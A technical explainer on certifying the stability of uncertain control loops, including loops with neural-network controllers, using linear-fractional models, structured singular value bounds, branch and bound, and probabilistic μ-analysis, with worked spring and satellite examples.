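The loop x'(t) = -x(t - τ) shows the size of the error. It is stable for delays below π/2, about 1.571. With the first-order approximation, the characteristic polynomial becomes (τ/2)s² + (1 - τ/2)s + 1, which is stable for every delay below 2. An engineer who relied on this model could certify the loop at a delay of 1.8, where the actual loop is unstable. The second-order approximation puts the limit at 1.583, which is much closer but still too high.

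Zhang, Knospe and Tsiotras (2003), in *New results for the analysis of linear systems with time-invariant delays*, prove that, in general, stability of the approximated system is necessary but not sufficient for stability of the real one. They correct the approximation by multiplying the frequency by a fixed factor slightly above 1. The corrected approximations for delays between 0 and τ then cover every phase shift that real delays in that range can cause, plus some that they can't.

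This restores soundness and makes the analysis slightly conservative. The factor is 1.2329 for a third-order approximation, 1.0315 for fourth order and 1.00363 for fifth order. The construction implies that an otherwise exact analysis certifies at least 81%, 97% or 99.6%, respectively, of the longest delay the loop can tolerate. Higher-order approximations make the model larger.

Lescher and Roos avoid the approximation error by representing each delay with a rational function of a parameter α. The function always has magnitude 1, and at each frequency they choose the range of α so that the phase shift runs from exactly -ωτ to 0. Each delay needs only two copies of α, compared with the 5 × 5 block of a fifth-order Padé approximation, but the range of α depends on frequency, which the analysis has to take into account. On an example with two states and one uncertain parameter, they certify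 stability for every delay up to 0.8894 seconds and find that a delay of 0.8983 seconds destabilises the loop.

Both methods assume that the delays are constant. They also compare the delay with its replacement one frequency at a time, which is valid when the rest of the loop is linear and doesn't change with time. A neural controller's activation functions mix frequencies, so neither replacement can support a guarantee for its loop without a further argument.

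### Writing a network in the same form

A feedforward network consists of known matrices and many copies of one scalar function, so it splits in the same way. Let v contain the inputs to the activation functions in every layer, and let w = φ(v) contain their outputs, where φ acts on each entry separately. The rest of the network is linear once the biases are written as weights on a constant input of 1.

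Take a network with two hidden layers of one unit each:

v₁ = a₁y + b₁, w₁ = φ(v₁)

v₂ = a₂w₁ + b₂, w₂ = φ(v₂)

u = a₃w₂ + b₃

Now let φ be ReLU, with weights a₁ = 2, a₂ = -1 and a₃ = 1 and biases b₁ = 1, b₂ = 2 and b₃ = -1. For y between -1/2 and 1/2, both units are active and the output is 1 - 2y - 0 = -2y + 1 before the last bias, so u = -2y. Below -1/2 the first unit is off and u = 1, and above 1/2 the second is off and u = -1. This is the controller with limited commands from the opening example, built from two layers of one unit instead of one layer of two. The weights and biases form one constant matrix:

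| | w₁ | w₂ | y | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| v₂ | -1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |

The part of the matrix that maps w to v, which we call D, has one nonzero entry, below the diagonal. In any feedforward network, each layer depends only on earlier ones, so D is zero on and above its diagonal if we list the layers in order. Two hidden layers of 64 units give a 128 × 128 D with one nonzero 64 × 64 block. *Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) works out the matrices for several other architectures, including residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, and convolutional networks.

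Biases are awkward in a stability proof, because the proof measures deviations from an equilibrium. The remedy is to subtract the equilibrium value from every signal. In the example, y = 0 gives v₁ = v₂ = w₁ = w₂ = 1. If we now use the same symbols for deviations from these values, the network becomes

v₁ = 2y, v₂ = -w₁, u = w₂

with the shifted activation φ̃(z) = max(z, -1). The biases have disappeared from the linear part and moved into φ̃. Shah and Cortés make the same kind of shift for their plants, while Junnarkar and colleagues use networks without biases so that the controller can't move the equilibrium.

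### One Δ for the plant and the network

We can now connect this network to the two-parameter plant. The plant already uses the signals with subscripts 1 and 2, so the network's signals become v₃, v₄, w₃ and w₄. Replacing y with x₁ and u with w₄ gives a single table for the closed loop:

| | x₁ | x₂ | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁' | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂' | -1 | -0.8 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 1 |
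| v₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 |

The four blocks of Δ multiply v₁ by δ₁, multiply v₂ by δ₂, and apply φ̃ to v₃ and v₄. A proof about this loop covers the uncertain spring, the uncertain damping, the network and their interactions. Junnarkar and colleagues give the matrices for a general linear plant and controller, with Δ containing the errors at the plant's input and the controller's activations.

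A product of two signals needs its own block. Shah and Cortés study plants in which a network's output multiplies the state. They write the product as w = Δv, where Δ contains the state's current value, and bound Δ by keeping the state within a chosen region.

The bump example has a product of this kind, because the controller's gain depends on the measured parameter δ. The loop is x' = -x + w with w = s(δ)x, and for any fixed machine s(δ) is a constant between 0 and the bump's height h. Treating s(δ) as a real block with that range gives an exact stability condition. The loop is stable for every δ if h is below 1 and unstable for some δ otherwise. This condition doesn't depend on the bump's width, which made the bump so hard to find by sampling. But the analyst has to know the range of s, and bounding the output range of a larger network is itself a hard problem.

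### Recurrent and implicit networks

A recurrent network has a memory that it updates at each step. In a linear-fractional model, this memory becomes part of the state, along with the plant's position and velocity, and the activations stay in Δ as before. Controllers with memory are useful when the measurements don't reveal the plant's full state.

In an implicit network, also called an equilibrium network, any entry of D can be nonzero. Its units can depend on one another in a loop, so computing the output requires solving w = φ(Dw + c), where c collects the measurements and biases. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, combine such an equation with memory. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use one without memory and solve it again for each measurement.

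The equation may have no solution, or several. With one ReLU unit, it is w = max(0, dw + c). For d = 2 and c = 1, there is no solution, because w can't be negative and 2w + 1 is greater than w whenever w is at least zero. For d = 2 and c = -1, both w = 0 and w = 1 are solutions. When d is below 1, every c gives exactly one solution, which is zero if c is negative or zero and c/(1 - d) if c is positive. As with uncertain matrices, the network is well posed if a unique solution exists for every c.

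With many units, it is harder to tell whether the solution is unique. El Ghaoui and colleagues replace every entry of D with its absolute value and compute the largest eigenvalue of the result. If this eigenvalue is below 1 and φ never increases the distance between two inputs, as is true of ReLU and tanh, the solution is unique and repeatedly substituting w into the right-hand side converges to it. For a feedforward network, the eigenvalue is always zero, and the substitution amounts to an ordinary pass through the layers.

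This test rejects some networks that are well posed. For example, a single ReLU unit with d = -5 has a unique solution, but the test rejects it because it ignores the sign of d. Revay and colleagues use a less restrictive condition that accounts for signs. It requires a diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries for which 2Λ - ΛD - DᵀΛ is positive definite, where Dᵀ is the transpose of D. For one unit, this reduces to d < 1, which is exactly the condition for a ReLU unit to be well posed. They also consider networks in which D is zero on and above the diagonal, so there is no equation to solve, and report that these often perform about as well.

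Connecting two well-posed systems in a feedback loop can produce a system that isn't well-posed. Suppose an accelerometer measures y = u, the acceleration of a unit mass under the force u, and the controller computes u = max(0, 2y + c). Together these give u = max(0, 2u + c), which has no solution when c is positive. In a real machine, the behavior would depend on small delays that the model ignores. For example, if the controller used the previous measurement at each step, its command would roughly double every time. The problem can't arise when the measurements depend only on the plant's state, as they do in the spring example.

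### Everything depends on the assumption about φ

Rewriting a network in this form is exact, since substituting w = φ(v) back into the table recovers the same controller. An unstable loop stays unstable, so the rewriting proves nothing by itself. A proof has to replace φ with a property simple enough to analyse, and it then covers every function with that property.

In the spring example, we can describe each activation by the ratio of its output to its input, so that w₃ = k₃v₃ and w₄ = k₄v₄. The command is then u = -2k₃k₄x₁, and the effective stiffness of the closed loop is 1 + 2δ₁ + 2k₃k₄. If we assume only that neither activation amplifies its input, both ratios lie between -1 and 1, so k₃k₄ can be -1. Even with δ₁ = 0, the stiffness could then be -1, which would make the loop unstable, so this assumption is too weak to prove stability.

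But φ̃ never reverses the sign of its input, so both ratios lie between 0 and 1. With δ₁ = 0, the stiffness stays between 1 and 3. This removes the obstacle but doesn't complete the proof, because the ratios change as the state moves. Inequalities like these are the usual way to describe activation functions in a stability proof.

An assumption can also be too strong. Near the equilibrium, φ̃(z) = z, but this does not hold everywhere. Assuming that it does would set both ratios to 1. With δ₁ = -1 and δ₂ = 0, the loop would then become x'' + 0.8x' + x = 0, which is stable from every starting state. But the real command can't exceed 1 in magnitude, so a mass released from rest at x = 1.1 accelerates away from the equilibrium. The linear-fractional model is correct in both cases, and the conclusion is wrong only because the assumption about φ̃ is false.

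## The structured singular value as a worst-case margin

With a loop in linear-fractional form, an engineer can ask how large Δ has to be before I - M(jω)Δ becomes singular at a frequency ω. The structured singular value, written μ, is the reciprocal of that size:

μ(M(jω)) = 1 / min{size(Δ) : Δ has the given block structure and det(I - M(jω)Δ) = 0}

For a diagonal Δ, the size is the largest |δ| among its entries. If no Δ with the given structure makes the matrix singular, μ is zero. A large μ means a small uncertainty can bring the loop to the edge of instability.

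The worst-case margin is 1 divided by the peak of μ over all frequencies. If Δ is smaller than this, no root can reach the imaginary axis, so a loop that is stable at Δ = 0 remains stable. Because the scaled uncertainty set has size 1, a margin above 1 proves stability for the whole set, while a margin of 0.5 proves it for only half of each parameter's range. This applies when everything in Δ is linear and doesn't change with time. A network's activation functions are nonlinear, so they require a different analysis, based on quadratic constraints.

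John Doyle defined μ in 1982, and Michael Safonov studied its reciprocal as a stability margin at about the same time. Engineers already used gain and phase margins, which measure how far the gain or phase of a single loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. A loop can have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable after a small change in a physical parameter. NASA's lecture *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) gives an example with a lightly damped vibration at 13 rad/s, whose frequency and damping are both uncertain by 20%. One controller contains a notch filter, which cancels the vibration at its nominal frequency. Its loop tolerates a 2.3-fold increase in gain or a phase shift of 65 degrees, but its worst-case margin is 0.19. The loop becomes unstable if the vibration frequency is 3.7% below nominal and the damping is about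 3% below nominal. A slower controller that attenuates high frequencies has a smaller phase margin, 55 degrees, but a worst-case margin of 3.17.

### The small-gain test

The small-gain test gives the simplest bound on μ, using only the sizes of M and Δ. Let γ be the most that M(jω) amplifies any vector at any frequency. If Δ amplifies every vector by less than 1/γ, a nonzero signal that travels once around the loop comes back smaller. No such signal can return unchanged, so I - MΔ can't be singular, and the margin is at least 1/γ.

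The test is sometimes exact, even for a loop whose failures random sampling would almost never find. One such loop is x' = (-1 + 1.1m)x, where m is the average of six uncertain parameters. Its M(s) is a 6 × 6 matrix with (1.1/6)/(s + 1) in every entry. The matrix norm is largest at ω = 0, where it equals 1.1, so the loop is stable whenever all six parameters are below 1/1.1, or about 0.909, in magnitude. Setting all six to 1/1.1 brings the loop to the edge of instability, so no larger bound would guarantee stability.

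More often, the small-gain test is conservative because it ignores the structure of Δ. NASA's lecture gives the example of a plant with two inputs and two outputs. Each input drives its own output, and the second input also drives the first output ten times as strongly. If Δ can be any 2 × 2 matrix at the plant's input, the margin is 0.196, and the destabilising Δ makes the first command leak into the second channel. If errors can act only within each channel, Δ is diagonal and must reach size 1 to destabilise the system, at which point one of the commands has no effect. An engineer who knows the hardware has to decide whether the leak is possible.

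### Two wrong answers for one spring

The plant with uncertain stiffness and damping shows how the answer depends on the frequencies and block types that the analyst chooses. Without a controller, it obeys

x'' + (0.8 + δ₂)x' + (1 + 2δ₁)x = 0

A root lies at s = jω when 1 + 2δ₁ = ω² and (0.8 + δ₂)ω = 0. For any ω above zero, this requires δ₁ = (ω² - 1)/2 and δ₂ = -0.8, so the smallest Δ that makes I - MΔ singular has size max(0.8, |ω² - 1|/2). At ω = 0, the second equation holds for any δ₂, so δ₁ = -0.5 is enough. Therefore μ is 2 at zero frequency and at most 1.25 at every other frequency, and the true margin is 0.5.

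Analysts often compute μ only on a grid of frequencies, usually a logarithmic one, which can't contain zero. However fine the grid is, the highest μ on it is 1.25, which suggests a margin of 0.8. An engineer who trusted this margin would accept δ₁ = -0.6 and δ₂ = 0. The plant would then obey x'' + 0.8x' - 0.2x = 0, and deviations would grow as e^(0.2t).

MathWorks' *Robustness and Worst-Case Analysis* warns that such discontinuities can hide problems in systems whose uncertain parameters are all real. A common remedy is to give each parameter a small imaginary part, which makes μ continuous. In the spring example, allowing imaginary parts of up to 0.01 brings the computed margin close to 0.5 at every frequency below about 0.07, so a frequency grid with a point in that range reveals the problem.

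The wrong block type has the opposite effect. If δ₁ and δ₂ can be any complex numbers, the smallest destabilising size at frequency ω becomes

√((1 - ω²)² + 0.64ω²) / (2 + ω)

which has a minimum of about 0.26 near ω = 0.89. A complex stiffness shifts the phase of the spring's force. At ω = 1, for example, δ₁ = -0.267j makes part of the force proportional to the velocity, which cancels two thirds of the damping. Setting δ₂ = -0.267 cancels the rest. No spring of constant stiffness behaves like this, so the result is sound but conservative.

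| Analysis of the spring | Margin | Critical frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Real parameters, all frequencies | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real parameters, grid without zero | 0.8 (unsafe) | any grid point up to 1.61 |
| Complex parameters | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| Any complex 2 × 2 matrix (small-gain test) | 0.24 | 0.86 |

In larger models, μ can reach its maximum in a narrow peak between two grid points. Halton and Hayes, in *On the Computation of the Maximal Structured Singular Value for Aeronautical Applications*, analysed a civil aircraft with 14 aerodynamic coefficients, each uncertain by 12%. On a grid of 75 frequencies from 0.1 to 10 rad/s, the highest upper bound on μ was 0.9992, which would just certify the aircraft. They then let an optimiser choose the frequency along with the coefficients. It found a combination that makes the loop singular at 0.71 rad/s, between two grid points, with every coefficient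 within about 10.9% of its nominal value. This proves that μ is at least 1.10 at that frequency.

### Bounding μ from both sides

Software usually computes lower and upper bounds on μ rather than its exact value. A lower bound comes with a Δ that destabilises the loop, which anyone can check by substituting it into the model. The true margin can't be larger than the size of this Δ. An upper bound proves that no Δ below a certain size destabilises the loop, so it guarantees a margin of at least that size. For one plant in the NASA lecture, the two bounds place the margin between 2.213 and 2.217.

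The search for a lower bound is an optimisation problem with many local optima. For real parameters, one successful algorithm follows the eigenvalues of the closed loop. It calculates how a small change in Δ would move each eigenvalue, then changes Δ step by step to push one of them to the imaginary axis while keeping Δ small. It needs only a coarse initial frequency grid, because the frequency changes as the eigenvalue moves. Roos, Lesprier and Biannic (2015), in *Systems Modeling Analysis and Control (SMAC) Toolbox*, compared eight algorithms on 29 models with only real parameters. The eigenvalue algorithm came within 0.9% of the best known lower bound on average. The standard power algorithm, which works well when some blocks are complex, fell short by 44%.

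Upper bounds start from the small-gain test and improve it by rescaling the signals. Let D be a diagonal matrix with positive entries. If Δ is also diagonal, D and Δ commute, so replacing M with DMD⁻¹ changes neither det(I - MΔ) nor the loop's stability. The replacement amounts to measuring the signals in different units, but it can greatly reduce the amplification that the small-gain test uses.

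In the spring example, we can do the whole calculation by hand. With D = diag(d, 1), the square of the largest amplification at frequency ω is

(4 + 4d² + ω²/d² + ω²) / ((1 - ω²)² + 0.64ω²)

With d = 1, this is the ordinary small-gain test, and the margin is 0.24. Now take d² = 1/2, so that the numerator becomes 6 + 3ω². To prove a margin of 0.25, we need the ratio to stay below 16, which means that

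16ω⁴ - 24.76ω² + 10 > 0

The left-hand side is a quadratic in ω² with a negative discriminant, so the inequality holds at every frequency, including those between grid points. This certifies that the loop tolerates any complex δ₁ and δ₂ up to size 0.25. Choosing the best d at each frequency raises the certified margin to 0.257, which is the exact value for complex parameters.

For real parameters, the upper bound has to use the fact that δ can't shift the phase of a signal. A second matrix G adds this information. The condition is that

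M\*DM + j(GM - M\*G) ≤ β²D

where M\* is the conjugate transpose of M, D now stands for the square of the earlier scaling matrix, and the inequality means that the right-hand side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. If some D and G satisfy it, μ is at most β. For a fixed β, the condition is linear in D and G, which makes it a linear matrix inequality (LMI), a type of convex condition that semidefinite programming can check reliably. At ω = 1 in the spring example, D alone certifies a size of 0.27, while D and G together certify the exact value of 0.8.

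The LMI still covers only one frequency, so Roos, Lesprier and Biannic compute D and G at one frequency and find the interval around it where the same matrices remain valid. They calculate the ends of the interval from the eigenvalues of another matrix, which generalises the discriminant calculation above. They then move to a frequency outside the interval and repeat until the intervals cover the whole range, so the resulting upper bound holds at every frequency.

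An upper bound above 1 leaves open whether the loop can become unstable. Halton, Hayes and Iordanov (2005), in *Worst Case Analysis of a Simple MIMO Mass-Spring-Damper System*, studied two masses connected by springs and dampers, with uncertainties of 50% in the masses, 40% in the springs and 30% in the dampers. A grid of 300 frequencies gave an upper bound of 0.92, and a test over frequency intervals gave 1.14. They concluded that some combination of values within these ranges makes the system unstable, although their search didn't find one.

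That conclusion is wrong. Every mass, spring and damper in the set is positive, and the dampers remove energy whenever anything moves, so every member of the set is stable. The interval test correctly showed that the grid had missed a peak in the upper bound, but the upper bound was far above μ there.

### Why exact computation is hard

Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general, because it can be used to solve difficult combinatorial problems. Take the loop

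x' = (-1 - Σ wᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ)x

where the sum runs over all pairs of n parameters and the weights wᵢⱼ are not negative. The expression in brackets is linear in each parameter separately, so its largest value over a box occurs at a corner, where every parameter is at its upper or lower limit. A pair contributes to instability when its two parameters have opposite signs. Finding the worst corner therefore means dividing n items into two groups so that the pairs split between the groups have the largest possible total weight.

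This is the maximum-cut problem, one of the standard NP-hard problems. No known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only as a power of n, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A method that always found the exact margin would also give the weight of the best split. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances, and the margin for a particular aircraft or satellite may be much easier to compute.

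One exact method for real parameters, published by de Gaston and Safonov in 1988, shows why computing μ exactly can take so long. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, describes it in a survey of algorithms for μ. If each parameter appears only once in Δ, det(I - MΔ) is linear in each of them. Its values over a box then lie inside the convex hull of its values at the corners, which is the smallest convex region of the complex plane containing those corner values. If this region excludes zero, no Δ in the box makes the matrix singular at that frequency. For the spring at ω = 1, the region excludes zero exactly when the parameters stay below 0.8 in magnitude, which is the correct answer. But a box in n parameters has 2ⁿ corners, which is about 8.8 trillion for 43 parameters.

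Branch and bound avoids checking every corner of the parameter box when an easier-to-compute bound is good enough. It splits the box into smaller boxes, computes upper and lower bounds on each, and splits again wherever the bounds are too far apart. For example, an analysis that treats the two copies of δ in the loop x' = -(0.5 + δ²)x as independent can't certify stability for δ between -1 and 1, because it includes cases where their product is -1. If we split the range at zero, both copies have the same sign in each half, so their product can't be negative and one easy bound per half proves stability for the whole range.

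For real parameters, branch and bound can make the gap between the bounds as small as the analyst wants, but the computation time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Roos and colleagues report that some models take hours or days. To reduce this time, they analyse the smaller parts of a box of parameter values only at frequencies where they have not already proved stability for the whole box. They also split the parameter that most affects the upper bound, instead of the one with the widest remaining range. On a biochemical model with 13 parameters, each repeated 39 times, splitting this way cut the time to reach a 10% gap from about ten hours to 25 minutes.

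### Performance as a stability question

A loop can be stable for every member of the uncertainty set and still perform badly. Engineers often measure performance by the worst-case gain, the largest amplification from an input r to an output y over all frequencies and all members of the set.

To calculate the worst-case gain from r to y, we connect y back to r through a fictitious block Δₚ, so that r = Δₚy. If the gain is g for some Δ at some frequency, a Δₚ of size 1/g makes the extended loop singular, and no smaller one does. The worst-case gain is therefore the reciprocal of the size of the smallest Δₚ that makes the extended loop singular for some Δ in the set.

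This calculation keeps Δ within its original range and scales only Δₚ, whereas ordinary μ scales both together. The version that scales some blocks while holding the others within fixed limits is called skew μ, and the worst-case gain is its largest value over all frequencies.

In the spring example, suppose δ₁ and δ₂ lie between -0.25 and 0.25, well within the stability margin. The gain from force to position peaks at 1.36 for the nominal plant and at 2.79 in the worst case, when stiffness and damping are both at their lower limits. NASA gives a larger example with an uncertain natural frequency and neglected dynamics in both input channels. The loop could tolerate about 2.2 times the modelled uncertainty before becoming unstable, but within the modelled uncertainty the gain from reference to error could rise from 1.13 to a worst case between 2.160 and 2.164.

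Skew μ is also useful when an engineer knows some parameters better than others. If measurements show that δ₁ stays between -0.4 and 0.4, the spring can't lose its stiffness, and δ₂ alone can reach 0.8 before the plant becomes unstable. Halton and Hayes similarly treat frequency as an additional real parameter with a fixed range, so they solve one skew μ problem for the whole interval instead of computing μ at many separate frequencies.

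### The MetOp satellite

MetOp is a European weather satellite with a large solar array and two long antennas, all of which can vibrate. Engineers at the manufacturer, Astrium, analysed its attitude controller before launch, and Beugnon, Girouart and colleagues describe the results in *Mixed µ-Analysis Applied to the Attitude Control of the MetOp Spacecraft*. Astrium had tried commercial μ software in the mid-1990s and found that such lightly damped structures produced resonance peaks too sharp for any practical frequency grid to resolve. The company then worked with ONERA to develop methods that need no frequency search.

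The engineers began with 21 uncertain vibration frequencies, 17 for the array and two for each antenna. They later added masses, inertias, positions and the stiffness of the array's drive, for a total of 73 uncertain quantities. Since the array rotates as the satellite orbits, they repeated each analysis at five array angles and checked that the worst cases changed smoothly from one angle to the next.

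The analysis found three kinds of destabilising combination. The first was interaction between vibrations near the controller's cutoff frequency, which the designers already knew about and the controller could handle within the expected parameter ranges. In the second, a 26% drop in the second antenna's lowest vibration frequency could destabilise the satellite. Random tests had already produced an unexplained anomaly of this kind, and the μ analysis identified the parameters and frequency responsible. The third, which Beugnon and colleagues call totally unexpected, combined changes in the array and both antennas.

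In one such case, the inertia of the satellite's body was about 36% below nominal, and one of the array's frequencies was 50% above it. One of the first antenna's frequencies was 57% below nominal, and one of the second antenna's was 43% above. Together, these deviations made the satellite unstable at 1.64 Hz. The engineers used the results to retune the controller.

The case is good evidence that μ analysis can find combinations that experienced engineers overlook, but weaker evidence that the satellite was in danger. Beugnon and colleagues put the typical uncertainty in a solar array's vibration frequencies at 20% to 30%, and several of the changes in their example are much larger. A search for the smallest destabilising Δ can return a combination that engineers consider unrealistic. Beugnon and colleagues excluded only impossible combinations, such as those in which a frequency would fall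 by more than 100%.

### Loops with many uncertain parameters

Kassarian and colleagues argue that μ analysis remains difficult to apply to industrial systems with many uncertain parameters, because the bounds are often either intractable to compute or too conservative to be useful. This is part of their case for sampling followed by local search, which works well on large models.

ONERA's results are more encouraging. Its researchers computed both bounds for 36 models, including aircraft, satellites, cars and a helicopter, with up to 28 uncertain parameters. For the seven models with complex blocks, the bounds differed by 0.39% on average. For the 29 with only real parameters, the average gap was 12.7%, although 19 had practically no gap. Branch and bound then reduced this average to 0.42% according to Roos and colleagues, or 0.95% according to ONERA's website.

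The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. A telescope model with 20 uncertain parameters and 70 states left almost no gap, while a small academic example with two parameters, each appearing twice, left a gap of 41% before splitting.

The hardest model was a space launcher with 28 parameters, some of them repeated. Before splitting, the upper bound certified a margin of only 0.37, although the smallest destabilising Δ the searches found had size 1.16. Branch and bound raised the certified margin to 1.05. With the usual scaling, this certifies the whole uncertainty set, which the first bound couldn't do. Splitting the most influential parameter each time reached this result in 15 minutes, but splitting the widest one never did.

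In nearly all of these models, branch and bound brought the upper bound down to the lower bound. The searches had therefore already found the true worst case, often within about a second, and most of the computing time went into proving that nothing worse existed. This supports Kassarian and colleagues' confidence in search, at least for models of this kind. Engineers who stop after the search save most of the computing time but have no proof that they have found the worst case.

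Their own satellite model has 43 uncertain parameters, more than any model in ONERA's set, and a Δ block of size 204. They didn't compute μ bounds for it, so it's unknown whether the bounds would have been loose. Certifying it would also face a different obstacle, because standard μ tools assume that the parameters vary independently within a box, and most of that box consists of physically impossible satellites. The certificate would have to cover those too, so a single unstable one would make it unobtainable.

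## Guaranteed bounds on the probability of failure

A controller cannot receive a worst-case certificate if even one combination of parameters is unstable, however unlikely that combination is. Control engineers disagree about whether to reject a controller for this reason.

Falcoz, Alazard and Pittet (2017), in *Probabilistic µ-analysis for system performances assessment*, draw on practice at Airbus Defence and Space to argue that a very unlikely combination of parameter values shouldn't force engineers to retune a controller. Engineers retune when μ exceeds 1, even if the combination responsible would almost never occur. A linear loop can't suppress disturbances at every frequency at once, so extra robustness usually reduces performance. The satellite then points less accurately every day to guard against a case that will probably never occur.

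Roos and colleagues also find μ too strict for many problems, and attribute this to an implicit assumption that every parameter is uniformly distributed. That isn't quite right, because μ depends only on which combinations of parameters are possible, not on their distribution.

Worst-case analysts see this as the strength of μ. Tests on a few dozen components may establish the average stiffness and its spread, but they reveal little about the extremes, where the failures are. Parameters may also be correlated, for example when one supplier's panels are all too soft. And a satellite's mass and stiffness hardly change over time, so a satellite that starts with a bad combination of parameters will keep it.

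Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2007) also claim, in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, that probabilistic methods may lead to safer designs than worst-case methods. To see how this could happen, suppose controller A becomes unstable when δ₁ exceeds 1, while controller B becomes unstable only when δ₁ and δ₂ both exceed 0.9. If both parameters lie between -1 and 1, A can be certified and B can't, because B fails in a corner that makes up 0.25% of the box. But if the real ranges are 20% wider than the engineer believed, A fails on 8.3% of the box and B on only 1.6%. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) similarly calculates the stable proportion of a box as the box grows past the margin. The example gives an engineer who is sure of the ranges no reason to prefer B, but it shows that a margin doesn't measure how likely failure is just beyond it.

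Part of the dispute comes from mixing up two distinctions, which Zhu, Huang and Doyle, in *Soft vs. hard bounds in probabilistic robustness analysis*, try to separate. One is between asking about the worst case and asking about a probability. The other is between an estimate and a guaranteed bound. All four combinations exist:

| Question | Estimate | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst case? | Local search | Upper bound on μ |
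| How likely is failure? | Monte Carlo sampling | Probabilistic μ-analysis |

### Adding up cells

Probabilistic μ-analysis uses branch and bound to sort the parameter box into stable, unstable and undecided cells. Khatri and Parrilo (1998), in *Guaranteed bounds for probabilistic μ*, developed algorithms of this kind for rare events, and *Computing hard bounds for probabilistic robustness* (2006) did the same for uncertain polynomials. Evain, Casati and colleagues (2023), in *Attitude Control Laws Validation Through Probabilistic µ-Analysis*, describe a recent version, which works roughly as follows:

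1. Test the loop at the centre of the box.
2. If the centre is stable, rescale the box so that every parameter runs from -1 to 1, and compute an upper bound on μ. A bound below 1 proves that the whole box is stable.
3. If the centre is unstable, use a μ bound to try to prove that the whole box is unstable. If no member of the box has a root on the imaginary axis, no root can cross it, so every member has as many growing modes as the centre.
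4. If neither proof succeeds, cut the box into smaller cells and repeat the procedure on each.
5. Stop cutting a cell when its probability is small enough to neglect, and leave it undecided.

When the parameters are independent, the probability of a cell is the product of the integrals of each parameter's density over its side of the cell. Adding up the probabilities of the stable, unstable and undecided cells separately gives p(stable), p(unstable) and p(undecided), which sum to 1.

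Every point in the unstable cells fails and no point in the stable cells does. The undecided cells may contain no failures, or nothing but failures. Therefore

p(unstable) ≤ P(failure) ≤ p(unstable) + p(undecided)

The algorithm draws no random samples, so these bounds have no sampling error and need no confidence level. They hold no matter when the engineer stops, and further cutting only brings them closer together.

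The plant with uncertain stiffness and damping is simple enough to do by hand. Without a controller, it is stable exactly when δ₁ > -1/2 and δ₂ > -0.8. Its margin is 0.5, so a single μ calculation proves stability only for the central quarter of the box. Now suppose both parameters are uniform on [-1, 1] and the μ bounds settle every cell that lies entirely on one side of the stability boundary. Two cuts in δ₁, at 0 and -1/2, separate the cells where the stiffness is negative. Repeated halving in δ₂ then closes in on -0.8:

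| Halvings in δ₂ | Stable | Unstable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.25% | 25.00% | 18.75% |
| 4 | 65.63% | 29.69% | 4.69% |
| 8 | 67.38% | 32.32% | 0.29% |
| 12 | 67.49% | 32.49% | 0.02% |

The last row uses only 27 cells to bound the failure probability between 32.49% and 32.51%. The exact value is 32.5%. By the formula Falcoz and colleagues use, random sampling would need about 265 million draws to estimate the probability to within 0.01 percentage points with 99% confidence.

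Roos and colleagues applied four successive programs to this plant. The first, from Falcoz and colleagues, took 1,208 seconds and proved 92.52% of the distribution stable, but did not classify the rest. The newest version of STOWAT, the STOchastic Worst-case Analysis Toolbox developed at ONERA, took less than a second. It found 92.79% stable and 7.20% unstable, and left 0.01% undecided.

### The probability depends on the distribution

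The STOWAT figures don't match the table above, although Roos and colleagues also describe the parameters as uniform. For a uniform distribution, the calculation is

P(stable) = (1.5/2) × (1.8/2) = 67.5%

so 32.5% of the plants should be unstable, not 7.2%. Falcoz and colleagues, who used the example earlier, calculate both this figure and the one for a normal distribution truncated to [-1, 1] with a standard deviation of 1/3. The second distribution gives

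P(stable) = 0.9344 × 0.9931 ≈ 92.8%

The corresponding failure probability is 7.205%, which lies inside STOWAT's interval from 7.20% to 7.21%. The word "uniform" is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and the interval is correct for the distribution the software actually used. But a reader who believed the description would underestimate the failure probability of a uniform population by a factor of 4.5.

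Narrower distributions change the answer much more, while the worst-case margin stays the same:

| Distribution of δ₁ and δ₂ | Probability of failure | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 32.5% | 0.5 |
| Truncated normal, standard deviation 1/3 | 7.2% | 0.5 |
| Truncated normal, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.62% | 0.5 |
| Truncated normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.00003% | 0.5 |

The last figure depends heavily on the assumption that the parameters follow a bell curve. If the engineer knows only that each parameter averages zero and has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, Chebyshev's one-sided inequality limits the probability that δ₁ is -1/2 or lower to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or 3.8%, and the probability that δ₂ is -0.8 or lower to 1.5%. The failure probability is therefore at most 5.4%, even if the parameters are correlated. The 3.8% limit would be reached if one in 26 of a supplier's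 springs were badly defective and the rest were good.

*A unified framework for deterministic and probabilistic D-stability analysis of uncertain polynomial* (2016) computes bounds of this kind for more complicated systems. In one example with three uncertain parameters, worst-case analysis can't rule out a bifurcation, a qualitative change in behaviour near the equilibrium. If the parameters' means equal their nominal values and their standard deviation is below 0.15, the probability of a bifurcation is less than 10%, whatever the shape of their distribution. Such a bound seems a sensible compromise when engineers have measured a mean and a spread but have no evidence about the tails.

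Another option is to choose a cautious distribution. *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (Bai, Tempo and Fu) uses two worst-case criteria to argue for the uniform distribution when the true one is unknown. In the spring example, the uniform distribution gives the highest failure probability among independent distributions that are symmetric about zero and whose density never increases away from zero. It is not cautious if the springs tend to be softer than nominal.

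### A peak that 100,000 samples missed

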